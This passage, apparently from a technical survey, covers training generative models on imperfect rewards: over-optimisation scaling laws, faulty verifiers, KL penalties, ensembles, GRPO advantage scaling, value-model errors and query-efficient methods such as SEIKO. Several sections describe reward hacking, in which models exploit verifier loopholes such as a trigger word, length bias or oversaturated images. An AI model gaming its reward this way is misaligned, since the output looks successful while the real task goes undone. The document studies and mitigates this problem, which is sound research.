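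The overall error rate is a much poorer guide to how much harm a verifier does. One planted verifier passed wrong answers close to the right number, whether above or below it. Egashira and colleagues then halved this range by keeping only one side. The new verifier made strictly fewer errors at the start and had a higher J, yet it did more harm, especially to OLMo. This is probably because passing errors on only one side trains the model to guess consistently too high or too low, whereas the right answer stays in the middle when errors on both sides pass.

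### Over-optimisation of graded rewards

Many rewards are graded scores from a learned model, with no single trigger to find. Training on such a score can improve the outputs at first, then make them worse even as the score keeps rising. This later stage is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurement of overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the trusted reward. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its comparisons of pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy in two ways: by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, and by best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy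 score.

They measured how far each method had moved the model by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The trusted reward R, relative to its starting value, followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where α describes the early gain and β the later loss. (This β is not the weight of the KL penalty.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/2β for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The formulas also imply that the entire gain is gone at four times the peak's KL divergence for best-of-n, and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. The best-of-n formula passed a real test: they chose it using data for n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

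Gao, Schulman and Hilton varied several parts of the setup:

- **Size of the reward model.** Larger proxies gave higher trusted rewards. For reinforcement learning, α barely changed with size, so the improvement came from a smaller β.
- **Amount of labelled data.** Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped.
- **Size of the generator.** A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from training than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

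They also show that simple noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. For outputs with a given proxy score, each extra point of proxy reward then brings, on average,

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true reward}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}$$

points of true reward. If the variances are equal, half of every gain is real. The true reward rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A falling true reward therefore points to errors that depend on the output, or to noise with a very different distribution.

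### What later work has changed

The basic pattern has held up well. *Direct alignment* methods train on human preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, although a quadratic in d fits about as well.

The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs perfectly, so selecting the highest-scoring outputs does no harm. Other proxies can make outputs worse from the start.

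Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, fill a gap left by the 2022 study, which found no clear law for the amount of labelled data. They treat optimisation as picking the best of many random candidates. If true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the gain over the starting model is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

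where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of the compared outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The comparisons carry no information about outputs that they don't include, so the gain can't exceed that of the best relevant output among them.

They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter model as the trusted reward and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest trusted reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, although a plain log M fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. Under the simplest version of the square-root law, 500 times as many comparisons raises the gain by only about 40%. The trend held when noise changed a third of the labels.

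The formula also suggests that K should grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify training the model about 2.3 units of KL divergence further. This increase is safer to use than any absolute limit, because Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted outputs from a fixed model, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence for the same gain.

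Over-optimisation also affects rewards based on written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, using a small model judge to check each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge that cost 20 times as much per token graded answers to a separate set of questions. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the small judge's score climbed to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score peaked at 67.5% around step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600.

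The fall in one judge's score while the other's rises is much better evidence of over-optimisation than the gap between their scores, because a constant difference in strictness could explain only the gap.

### Over-optimisation in images and video

*FewStepRL* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared seven training methods on a model that makes an image in four steps. In one experiment, the reward was the sum of three learned scores: HPSv2 and PickScore, which predict human preferences, and CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The paper also tracked scores not used in training, including an aesthetic score and HPSv3, a newer preference model.

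The two methods that raised the training reward most, FewStepOPSD and ReFL, compute how small changes to an image would alter its score and train the generator to make the changes that raise it. Over 400 iterations, they raised the reward from 1.45 to 1.64 and 1.62, respectively. Their aesthetic and HPSv3 scores peaked by iteration 100 and then declined. Each run generated 1,152 images per iteration, or about 346,000 after iteration 100. The final HPSv3 scores of 13.1 and 13.2 were well above the starting 10.3, so most of the improvement survived.

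In a second experiment, a narrower reward did far more damage. The reward was the share of requested text that a text-recognition program could read in the image. One method, DMDAWM, raised this share from 50% to 94% in 200 iterations, while its HPSv3 score fell from 12.86 to 5.05. This could happen even if the program misread nothing, because the reward gave no credit for preserving the rest of the picture.

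The training method mattered too. After 100 iterations, MeanFlowNFT reached 85% on text with an HPSv3 of 10.64, while DMDNFT reached 83% with an HPSv3 of 7.58. Each result comes from a single run, but the HPSv3 gap is large.

Adding a safeguard to a reward does little if another part outweighs it. In the video experiment, the reward had four parts, but two versions of HPSv3 supplied 96% of it. The method that increased the total reward the most also lowered the score for matching the prompt from 1.85 to 1.68, even though that score was part of the reward.

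Wang and Yu (2025) report in *Coefficients-Preserving Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with Flow Matching* that images from models trained on PickScore or HPSv2 often contained too much detail. They acknowledge that this can count as reward hacking.

### Limiting how far the generator moves

A KL penalty makes it costly to reach outputs that the reference model rarely produces, which are often the ones that the reward misjudges. With a penalty of weight β, the distribution that maximises the training objective is

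$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}$$

where r̂ is the proxy reward. If the proxy overrates an output by 1, that output becomes e^{1/β} times more probable than it should be, relative to the others. The factor is 2.7 when β is 1, about 22,000 when β is 0.1 and about 72 billion at DeepSeekMath's 0.04. Real runs usually stop well before this optimum, but the formula shows that a light penalty offers little lasting protection against a badly overrated output. As *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues, the penalty limits the damage without repairing the reward.

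Experimental results differ on whether the penalty does more than stopping early. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that, at any given KL divergence, the trusted reward was the same with and without the penalty, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings. In Liu and colleagues' image runs, the penalty preserved variety and early stopping was no substitute for it. The two results may be compatible, because a single trusted score can stay the same while variety falls.

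Wang and Yu left the penalty out of most of their image experiments because it slows training. The exception was the GenEval object test, where training without the penalty degraded badly or collapsed. They reported scores of 94–95% without it and 97% with it on that test, so the scores without it were presumably recorded before the decline. Lin and colleagues used a very light penalty throughout their runs, and it wasn't enough.

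*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference while training on a fixed dataset can make it exploit the reward more once it starts learning from its own outputs.

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on large gradients. The new penalty steers training towards outputs whose reward barely changes when the model changes slightly, on the theory that misjudged outputs often sit on sharp peaks of the reward. In a run on grade-school mathematics with a small model as the judge, true accuracy collapsed without the gradient penalty but not with it.

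Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't cover rewards that are wrong over a wide, flat region. A verifier that passes every answer containing "python" probably creates such a region, because once an answer contains the word, other small changes don't affect its score.

### Combining several reward models

An ensemble averages the scores of several reward models, or takes the lowest, so that an output must score well on more than one of them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors average out to zero, the gap between the trained model's true reward and the best possible reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of members, so four times as many members would halve the gap.

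Members trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and averaging can't remove those. If each member's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation c, the average has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{n}\right)$$

If the errors of ensemble members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging three members reduces the typical error by only 18%, and averaging infinitely many would reduce it by only 29%. Training can exploit the remaining error. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites experiments in which ensembles reduced over-optimisation, but generators still exploited features that every member overrated.

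Lin and colleagues' image reward combines PickScore, HPSv2 and CLIPScore. According to Wang and Yu, preference scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 commonly build on CLIP, the network behind CLIPScore, so the three scores probably make some of the same errors. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes another option, an image method called GARDO that penalises outputs on which the reward is uncertain. This penalty can't catch errors where the reward's uncertainty is low.

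*Rubric Dropout* gets a similar effect without extra queries. At each step, it leaves out a random 30% or 50% of the criteria for a prompt, using the same selection for every answer in the group, so no single criterion earns a reward every time. In the science experiment, the trusted score fell by 18.0 points with 30% dropout and 16.4 points with 50%, compared with 21.5 without dropout. The decline was still severe, perhaps because the same lenient judge graded the remaining criteria.

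### Checking against a trusted reward

A second check helps only if it fails on different outputs from the first. The strongest second check is the trusted reward itself, used for some of the training steps. When Egashira and colleagues used it at every tenth step, most of the harm from the plateau-causing verifiers disappeared. This took about 12,800 trusted queries out of 128,000.

The models usually kept the trigger anyway and learned to combine it with correct answers, so the faulty verifier passed everything. The steps it scored had no further effect. From then on, all the learning came from the trusted steps, which is why progress looked delayed.

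With "python", using trusted rewards on one step in ten slowed the collapse only slightly, and preventing it took one step in two. The nine faulty steps probably drove out right answers faster than the one trusted step could bring them back. Occasional trusted rewards therefore suit flaws that are compatible with good answers, but if a flaw replaces good answers, the verifier needs to be fixed.

Another option is to use the trusted reward only to decide when to stop training. This would have worked well in the rubric experiments. In science, the ordinary run peaked at 67.5%, while the better dropout run averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600. The ordinary run's best checkpoint therefore scored about ten points higher than continued training with dropout, though choosing the peak in hindsight somewhat overstates the gain. Early stopping and dropout can also be combined, since the dropout runs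 peaked slightly higher, at 69.4% and 69.8%.

Deciding when to stop training is difficult. Because of noise, an audit of 100 outputs could miss the fall of about three points in medicine, though it would easily detect the 21-point fall in science. Different trusted scores can also peak at different times. FewStepOPSD's aesthetic score peaked by iteration 100, but its score on GenEval2, which tests whether images follow their prompts, was highest at iteration 400.

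A decline can also be temporary. When "python" answers passed 80% of the time, Qwen's accuracy fell at first and began to recover after about step 100, so a strict stopping rule would have ended the run at its worst point. *GRPO-Guard* (2025) also warns that early stopping can leave a model undertrained. It is safer to save checkpoints often, continue for a while after an apparent peak, and then return to the best checkpoint.

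Stopping training preserves what the model learned before errors in the reward began to make it worse, but any further progress needs a better reward. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses a budget of trusted labels to correct the proxy reward before training begins. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels during training also slows over-optimisation, though *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each round helps less than the one before.

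## Recognising and stopping unstable training

Training can also fail because of how the algorithm turns scores into updates. GRPO can magnify meaningless score differences, and it gets no signal from groups whose scores are all equal. Algorithms with a learned value model can pass that model's errors on to the generator.

### When near-ties cause full-sized updates

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards, so the advantages depend on the relative spacing of the scores, not on the size of the gaps. If four images score 0.801, 0.802, 0.803 and 0.804, their standard deviation is about 0.0011 and their advantages are −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 give the same advantages, although the gaps are 200 times as wide.

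If every score also contained random error with a standard deviation of 0.003, the worst image in the first group would outscore the best one 24% of the time, but this would almost never happen in the second group.

Random mistakes like these mainly add noise, but a consistent bias does more harm. If a scoring model gives slightly higher scores to saturated colours, the bias hardly matters when images differ a lot in quality, but it determines their ranking when they are nearly equal. GRPO then trains on that ranking as strongly as it would on a real difference in quality.

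Pass/fail rewards largely avoid this problem. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that the largest standard deviation in a mixed group of eight pass/fail rewards is 1.51 times the smallest. With graded rewards, the standard deviation can be arbitrarily close to zero. If seven scores are equal and the eighth is slightly higher, the eighth gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single right answer among seven wrong ones.

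Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this effect "illusory advantage" in *Pref-GRPO*. They trained the image model FLUX.1-dev with eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the scorer, the reward kept rising, but the images became badly oversaturated from about step 160. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2's scores were closer together within each group, which fits the explanation, but a comparison of two scorers can't establish the cause.

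Their remedy replaces scores with pairwise comparisons. A preference model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of the other images it beats. They tested the method on GenEval and on UniGenBench, which has 600 prompts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge whether images match them.

| Training reward | UniGenBench | GenEval |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 61.3 | 62.9 |
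| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 |
| Win rates calculated from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Win rates from the pairwise preference model | 69.5 | 70.5 |

Switching from UnifiedReward's scores to win rates calculated from the same scores accounted for only 0.7 of the 5.8-point gain on UniGenBench that Wang and colleagues report. The other 5.1 points came with the change of preference model. The sample images better support their conclusion that relative comparison is the key to stability, because the dark style was much weaker after the switch to win rates alone.

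*Pref-GRPO* doesn't stop the amplification, because it still divides by the group's standard deviation. A consistent ranking of four images gives win rates of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which again produce advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, however similar the images are. Even a preference model that chose at random would usually produce full-sized advantages. Win rates do limit outliers. In a consistent ranking of eight images, the top image gets an advantage of +1.53, whereas with scores it could get up to +2.65. The rest of the benefit probably comes from ranking the images more accurately.

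The method tolerated random errors fairly well. Reversing 10% of the comparisons lowered the UniGenBench score from 69.5 to 67.9, which was still higher than in any run trained on scores instead of comparisons.

Comparing images also takes more queries than scoring them. Eight images need 8 scores or 28 pairwise comparisons, and 16 images need 16 scores or 120 comparisons. In Wang and colleagues' timing test, scoring took 3 seconds per step for groups of eight and comparisons took 7. For groups of 16, scoring took 5 seconds and comparisons took 22. The extra comparisons are manageable for a model running on the developer's own hardware, but too expensive with paid human raters. Calculating win rates from existing scores needs no extra queries.

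### Other ways to scale the advantages

**Centring rewards without dividing by their standard deviation**, as in Dr. GRPO, makes the largest advantage 0.0015 in the first group of images and 0.3 in the second. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) tested this with graded rewards, multiplying every advantage by a fixed factor of 6. The reward rose faster and peaked higher than with standard GRPO, but that is only weak evidence that the outputs were better.

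Centring rewards without dividing by their standard deviation σ also reduces learning on hard prompts. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update from a prompt with pass/fail rewards is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it. If the generator solves a prompt 1% of the time, σ is about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a prompt it solves half the time. So the hard prompt gets about a fifth of the other prompt's weight with the division, and about a twenty-fifth without it.

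Results differ on how much this matters. In *SeeUPO* (2026), an agent completed 39.9% of tasks on the AppWorld benchmark after training without normalisation and 62.4% after training with normalisation within groups. Unnormalised advantages can be much smaller, so a higher learning rate might have closed some of the gap. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found almost no difference after training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Standard GRPO reached 52.6%, while two runs of Dr. GRPO reached 52.9% and 54.4%. The rewards were pass/fail, so Dr. GRPO had little amplification to remove.

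**One spread for the whole batch** keeps the division but uses the same divisor for every prompt. Tang, Xie and Lin (2026), in *MeanFlowAdvantage*, compute

$$A = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{r - \bar r}{Z},\,-1,\,1\right)$$

where r̄ is the average reward for the prompt and Z is the typical distance of all rewards in the batch from their own prompt's average. If a batch contained just the two groups of images above, Z would be 0.158. The largest advantage would be about 0.009 in the close group, and 1.90 in the wide group before clipping reduced it to 1.

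Tang and colleagues' method beat its closest competitor on all eight image measures, but both methods scale advantages this way, so the result doesn't test the choice of scaling. *SeeUPO* does compare batch scaling with group scaling. Batch scaling reached 63.6% on AppWorld, slightly above group scaling, and the two were level on a test of tool use. However, batch scaling depends on the other prompts in the batch. If nearly every group is close to a tie, Z also becomes tiny and the amplification returns.

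**Reshaping the advantages** goes further by shrinking small differences more than large ones. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) raises each reward's distance from the group average to a power above 1, keeps its sign, and measures spread across the whole batch. With a power of 2, for example, distances of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.09 and 0.01, so the larger distance goes from three times the smaller one to nine times.

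They trained FLUX.1-dev on a mix of HPSv2.1 and CLIPScore. Its GenEval score fell from 0.66 to 0.54 with DanceGRPO, a version of GRPO for images, but rose to 0.67 with their method. On long prompts in a newer version of UniGenBench, both methods lowered the model's score from 69.2, DanceGRPO to 65.7 and theirs to 68.3. The comparison changes the power and the divisor together, so it doesn't show which of them helped.

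The method assumes that large score differences are real. This may be reasonable for image scores that cluster closely, but it is risky when a verifier has a loophole, because the outputs that exploit it can have the largest advantages.

Sun and colleagues also suggest **dropping prompts with a small spread**, but don't test it. A sensible cutoff is a small multiple of the scorer's random error, which the developer can measure with the repeat queries described earlier. For a deterministic scorer, the developer can instead base the cutoff on how much the score changes after harmless edits.

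**Adding a constant to the divisor** is simpler. Many programs already add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger one also limits amplification. With a constant of 0.01, the largest advantage is 0.13 in the close group and 1.28 in the wide group.

The table compares the methods on the two groups of four images. The middle column gives the largest advantage in the wide group divided by the largest in the close group.

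| Method | Wide group relative to close group | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 1 | Information about the size of the gaps |
| Win rates | 1 | The same, plus extra queries if a model compares the pairs |
| Larger constant in the divisor (0.01) | 10 | Automatic adjustment to the reward's scale |
| Batch-wide spread, clipped at 1 | 105 | Independence from the other prompts, and differences above the limit |
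| Centring only | 200 | Adjustment to the reward's scale, and weight on hard prompts |
| Reshaping with a power of 2 | 40,000 | Small but real improvements |
| Dropping close groups | No update from the close group | The queries already spent on those groups |

A batch-wide spread is a good first choice for a graded reward because it needs no extra queries and adapts to the reward's scale. There is less reason to change standard GRPO when the reward is pass/fail.

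### When every output gets the same score

Groups with equal scores, from which the generator learns nothing, become common when prompts are very easy or very hard. For a generator that solves a prompt with probability s, the chance that all G answers get the same verdict from a perfect verifier is

$$s^G + (1-s)^G$$

With 16 answers per prompt, the chance that all of them get the same score is 19% for a prompt the generator solves 90% of the time and 85% for one it solves 99% of the time. The percentages are the same for prompts it fails 90% or 99% of the time. In a batch of 64 prompts solved 99% of the time, only about ten would contribute to the update, but the developer would still pay for all 1,024 scores.

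The signal-to-noise ratio also falls by a factor of about 2.6 when there are ten useful prompts instead of 64. Adam, the usual optimiser, divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so its steps can stay nearly as large even though they contain more noise.

DAPO discards uniform groups and samples more prompts until the batch is full. At a success rate of 99%, filling 64 places would take about 430 prompts and 6,900 reward queries. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that keeping only mixed groups also distorts the advantages. On a prompt that the generator solves 1% of the time, a right answer's advantage would be about +9.9 if calculated from the true success rate, but a mixed group of eight gives at most +2.65. On a prompt it solves 99% of the time, a right answer's advantage should be +0.10, but a mixed group of eight gives at least +0.38.

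*Part I* (2025) describes another option, which is to subtract the average score of the whole batch instead of each prompt's average. Groups whose answers are all correct then get positive advantages, and groups whose answers are all wrong get negative ones. This uses every score, but it rewards answers for belonging to an easy prompt and still doesn't show which answer to a given prompt is best.

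Verifier errors can hide the problem. Suppose a generator solves a prompt 99% of the time. With a perfect verifier, only 8% of groups of eight answers would be mixed. If the verifier rejects 5% of right answers, 39% would be mixed, and the run would appear to have plenty of signal. But 83% of the rejected answers would be right, so most of the answers that training discouraged would be correct. A developer should check some of the rejected answers in mixed groups, especially late in training.

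### Errors in a learned value estimate

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) doesn't need groups, because its value model predicts the final score from each point in an answer. Let V_t be the prediction before the generator writes token t, and r_t the reward for that token, which is usually zero until the end. Leaving out the optional discount on later rewards, the advantage of a token is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

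where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later changes count. If λ is 1, the sum reduces to the rewards from that point on minus V_t. An error in V_t then affects every possible next token equally, so it adds scatter but favours none of them. If λ is below 1, errors in later predictions can favour particular tokens.

Suppose the value model has learned from a faulty reward that longer answers score better. Continuing an answer instead of ending it might raise the predicted score from 0.60 to 0.65, even though the answer is no more likely to be right. With λ at 0, the token that continues the answer gets an advantage of +0.05, so training makes longer answers more likely.

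In *VRPO*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2025) try to make the value model less sensitive to such errors. They add a bottleneck that penalises the model for keeping information it doesn't need to predict the score. They also train the model to predict the words of the answer, mainly where it is most uncertain, so that it keeps representing their meaning.

In the main test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter model to handle service conversations, using a learned reward model. GPT-4o rated how well the trained model completed its tasks. They also tried applying their technique to the reward model instead of the value model.

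| Training step | GRPO | PPO | PPO with improved reward model | VRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| 50 | 83.6% | 88.2% | 85.5% | 88.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 88.1% |
| 150 | 39.1% | 52.4% | 55.5% | 85.3% |
| 200 | 36.3% | 48.1% | 49.8% | 83.8% |

VRPO greatly slowed the decline, but ordinary PPO was just as good at step 50, so stopping then would have worked equally well. The value model can't be the only cause of the decline, because GRPO doesn't have one and declined first. Zhu and colleagues found that answers grew much longer under PPO and GRPO but not under VRPO. This suggests that the reward favoured length and that the improved value model made this bias harder to exploit.

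They also trained a weaker model on mathematics problems, using the model's own majority answers as labels. Its average over seven tests was 22.4% before training, 14.4% after GRPO, 20.6% after PPO, 23.7% after Dr. GRPO and 25.1% after VRPO. VRPO solved three more of the 30 AIME problems than Dr. GRPO, which is enough to account for its whole lead. Dr. GRPO's lead over GRPO is much more convincing, but it may not come from removing the standard deviation, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length.

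A useful check on a value model is its explained variance:

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R - V)}{\mathrm{Var}(R)}$$

where R is the score it tries to predict. A value near 1 means accurate predictions, and a value at or below 0 means that the model predicts no better than a constant. Zhu and colleagues calculate R partly from the value model's own predictions, so comparing V with the actual final scores is a stricter test. Even then, a value model can accurately predict a faulty reward, so a high figure doesn't show that the reward is right.

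### Learning rate, batch size and group size

The effects of these settings follow mostly from the formulas above, and a short test run should confirm them for a particular model.

**A lower learning rate** makes each update smaller, so random errors from near-ties have more time to cancel out. If the errors are systematic, it mostly delays the damage. When most groups are uniform, it makes training less sensitive to the remaining noise but can't restore the missing signal. With PPO, it gives the value model more time to keep up with the generator. Zhu and colleagues set the value model's learning rate ten times higher than the generator's.

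**Using more prompts per batch** averages out the random error from near-ties and provides more mixed groups. It also makes the spread measured across the batch steadier and gives a value model more varied examples. It doesn't reduce a bias that affects every prompt, and the number of queries grows in proportion to the number of prompts.

**Larger groups** reduce the share of uniform groups. For a prompt with a 10% success rate, that share is 43% with eight answers, 19% with 16 and about 0.1% with 64. But larger groups don't prevent amplification, because they only give a more accurate estimate of the same small spread. They also raise the largest possible advantage, from 2.65 with eight answers to 7.94 with 64, so a single false positive can change the model more. With 1,024 queries in total and the same success rate, going from eight answers to 16 lowers the expected number of mixed groups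 from 73 to 52, because the batch contains half as many prompts. Group size has no direct effect on a value model's errors.

### Reading the training curves

A developer needs more than the average reward to diagnose a run. Other useful measurements are a held-out score, answer length, the spread of rewards within groups, the share of groups in which every answer passes, and the share in which every answer fails. Entropy is also useful, and measures how evenly the generator spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It normally falls somewhat as the generator learns, so a fall is a warning mainly when the held-out score has stopped improving.

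Gradient size can also help identify unstable training, but it isn't reliable on its own. Tang and colleagues tested altered versions of their method. One collapsed after about 670 steps and ended with gradients about 460 times the normal size. Another had gradients 12 times the normal size and didn't collapse. A third, which ignored outputs with negative advantages, collapsed by step 22, but its gradients were close to normal when they stopped the run.

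As the previous section described, exploitable reward errors can make training plateau or collapse with any of these algorithms. Performance can also decline suddenly in online RLHF, which gathers new preferences during training (see the section on how often to query the reward).

| Sign | Likely cause | Check that confirms it | First thing to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward rises while the held-out score falls | Exploitable errors, possibly amplified by near-ties | Score fresh outputs with the trusted reward, and compare the spread within groups with the scorer's random error | Return to the best checkpoint, then repair the reward, or use a batch-wide spread if near-ties are common |
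| Entropy falls while the held-out score is flat | The generator is settling on a few kinds of answer | See whether the score with several attempts per prompt is falling | Add or strengthen the KL penalty |
| Answers get shorter | The reward accepts empty or incomplete answers, or the model has stopped padding | Read the shortest high-scoring answers | Repair the reward if those answers are wrong; otherwise change nothing |
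| Answers get longer without improving | The reward or value model favours length | Compare the scores of short and long answers that are equally good | Remove the length bias from the reward |
| More groups in which every output passes | The prompts are too easy, or every output uses the same loophole | Check some of these outputs with the trusted reward | Use harder prompts, or repair the verifier |
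| More groups in which every output fails | The prompts are too hard, or the verifier is broken | Run known right answers through the verifier | Use easier prompts, or repair the verifier |
| Explained variance falls towards zero | The value model can't keep up with the generator | Compare its predictions with actual final scores | Lower the generator's learning rate |
| Held-out score drops suddenly | An oversized update, answers cut off at the length limit, or a scoring failure | Look at gradients, cut-off answers and verifier crashes just before the drop | Return to the last good checkpoint, and lower the learning rate if the gradients jumped |

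## Getting more out of each expensive reward query

When every score takes a laboratory test or a long simulation, a developer can't score all the outputs that training needs. The developer can get more from a limited number of queries by training the generator mostly on a surrogate, querying the trusted reward only where the score will be informative, or reusing each score for several updates.

All three approaches rely on predictions about unscored outputs, and those predictions tend to be least accurate for the outputs that training favours. A surrogate learns from the outputs of earlier versions of the generator. Training then moves the generator towards outputs with high predicted rewards, which may be unlike anything in the surrogate's data. Choosing the outputs with the highest predictions also favours those whose rewards are overestimated. Suppose 1,000 candidates are equally good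 and the surrogate's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The candidate with the highest predicted score will then look about 0.32 better than it is. This is the over-optimisation described earlier, except that the developer can now spend part of the budget on correcting the surrogate during training.

### SEIKO: query, refit, update

Uehara and colleagues built SEIKO for diffusion models with expensive rewards. It starts from a pretrained generator and no scores, then repeats five steps:

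1. Sample a batch of outputs from the current generator.
2. Query the trusted reward once for each output.
3. Add the answers to those from all earlier rounds.
4. Fit a surrogate r̂ to the whole collection, along with an estimate ĝ of how wrong the surrogate could be about any given output.
5. Train the generator on r̂ + ĝ without further queries, and return to step 1.

In round i, step 5 looks for the distribution p that maximises

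$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\hat r_i(x)+\hat g_i(x)\big]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{\text{pre}})-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_{i-1})$$

where p_pre is the pretrained generator and p_{i−1} is the generator from the previous round.

Adding the uncertainty ĝ to the score pushes the generator towards outputs on which the surrogate has the least data. This risk is justified when the next round of queries will test those outputs, because the queries will either show that the generator has found something new and good or lower the surrogate's estimate. No query follows the last update, so a developer who plans to use the final generator has a reason to leave ĝ out of that update, although SEIKO's published algorithm keeps it.

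Uehara and colleagues compute the bonus in two ways. The first, called UCB for "upper confidence bound", is

$$\hat g(x)=C\,\min\!\left(1,\ \sqrt{\phi(x)^{\top}(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}\phi(x)}\right)$$

where φ(x) is a list of features from the surrogate's last layer, Σ adds up the products φφᵀ over all scored outputs, and C and λ are constants. In the simplest case, every output has exactly one feature and λ is 1. An output that shares its feature with n scored outputs then gets a bonus of C/√(n+1), which falls from C to a tenth of C after 99 queries. The other version, bootstrap, fits three or four copies of the surrogate to random resamples of the data and uses the highest of their predictions.

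The two KL penalties have different jobs. The α penalty keeps the generator near the pretrained model, so that it goes on producing real proteins or natural-looking images. The β penalty keeps it near the model whose outputs the developer has just scored, where the surrogate has fresh data. The best distribution for step 5 is

$$p_i(x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{pre}}(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\;p_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i(x)+\hat g_i(x)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

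An output with zero probability under the pretrained model therefore always keeps zero probability, and Uehara and colleagues conclude that SEIKO avoids invalid designs. This protection is weaker in practice because the random noise a diffusion model adds during sampling gives almost any image a tiny probability. A high enough surrogate score can outweigh that low probability.

SEIKO also guarantees a bound on how far its generators fall short of any other generator, when each is scored by its true reward minus α times its KL divergence from the pretrained model. Averaged over the rounds, the shortfall is at most twice the surrogate's average uncertainty about the SEIKO generators' own outputs. If the reward is a linear function of d known features, this bound shrinks roughly as d/√K after K single-query rounds, so halving it takes four times as many queries.

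The guarantee requires ĝ to be at least as large as the surrogate's true error, and β to equal (i − 1)α in round i. With this β, the formula above reduces to the pretrained model reweighted by the average of all the surrogates so far, so each new surrogate has less influence than the last. The experiments depart from both conditions because they used one fixed β per task and took the highest of three or four neural networks' predictions, which can still be below the true reward.

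Uehara and colleagues compared methods with equal query budgets. The table gives the average score after training, and the last column shows the better of SEIKO's two versions.

| Task | Queries | Surrogate fitted once | PPO on the trusted reward | SEIKO without the bonus or β penalty | SEIKO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein fluorescence | 2,000 | 3.66 | 3.63 | 3.62 | 3.87 |
| Drug-likeness of molecules | 10,000 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
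| Aesthetic score of images | 15,360 | 7.22 | 6.13 | 6.24 | 8.17 |

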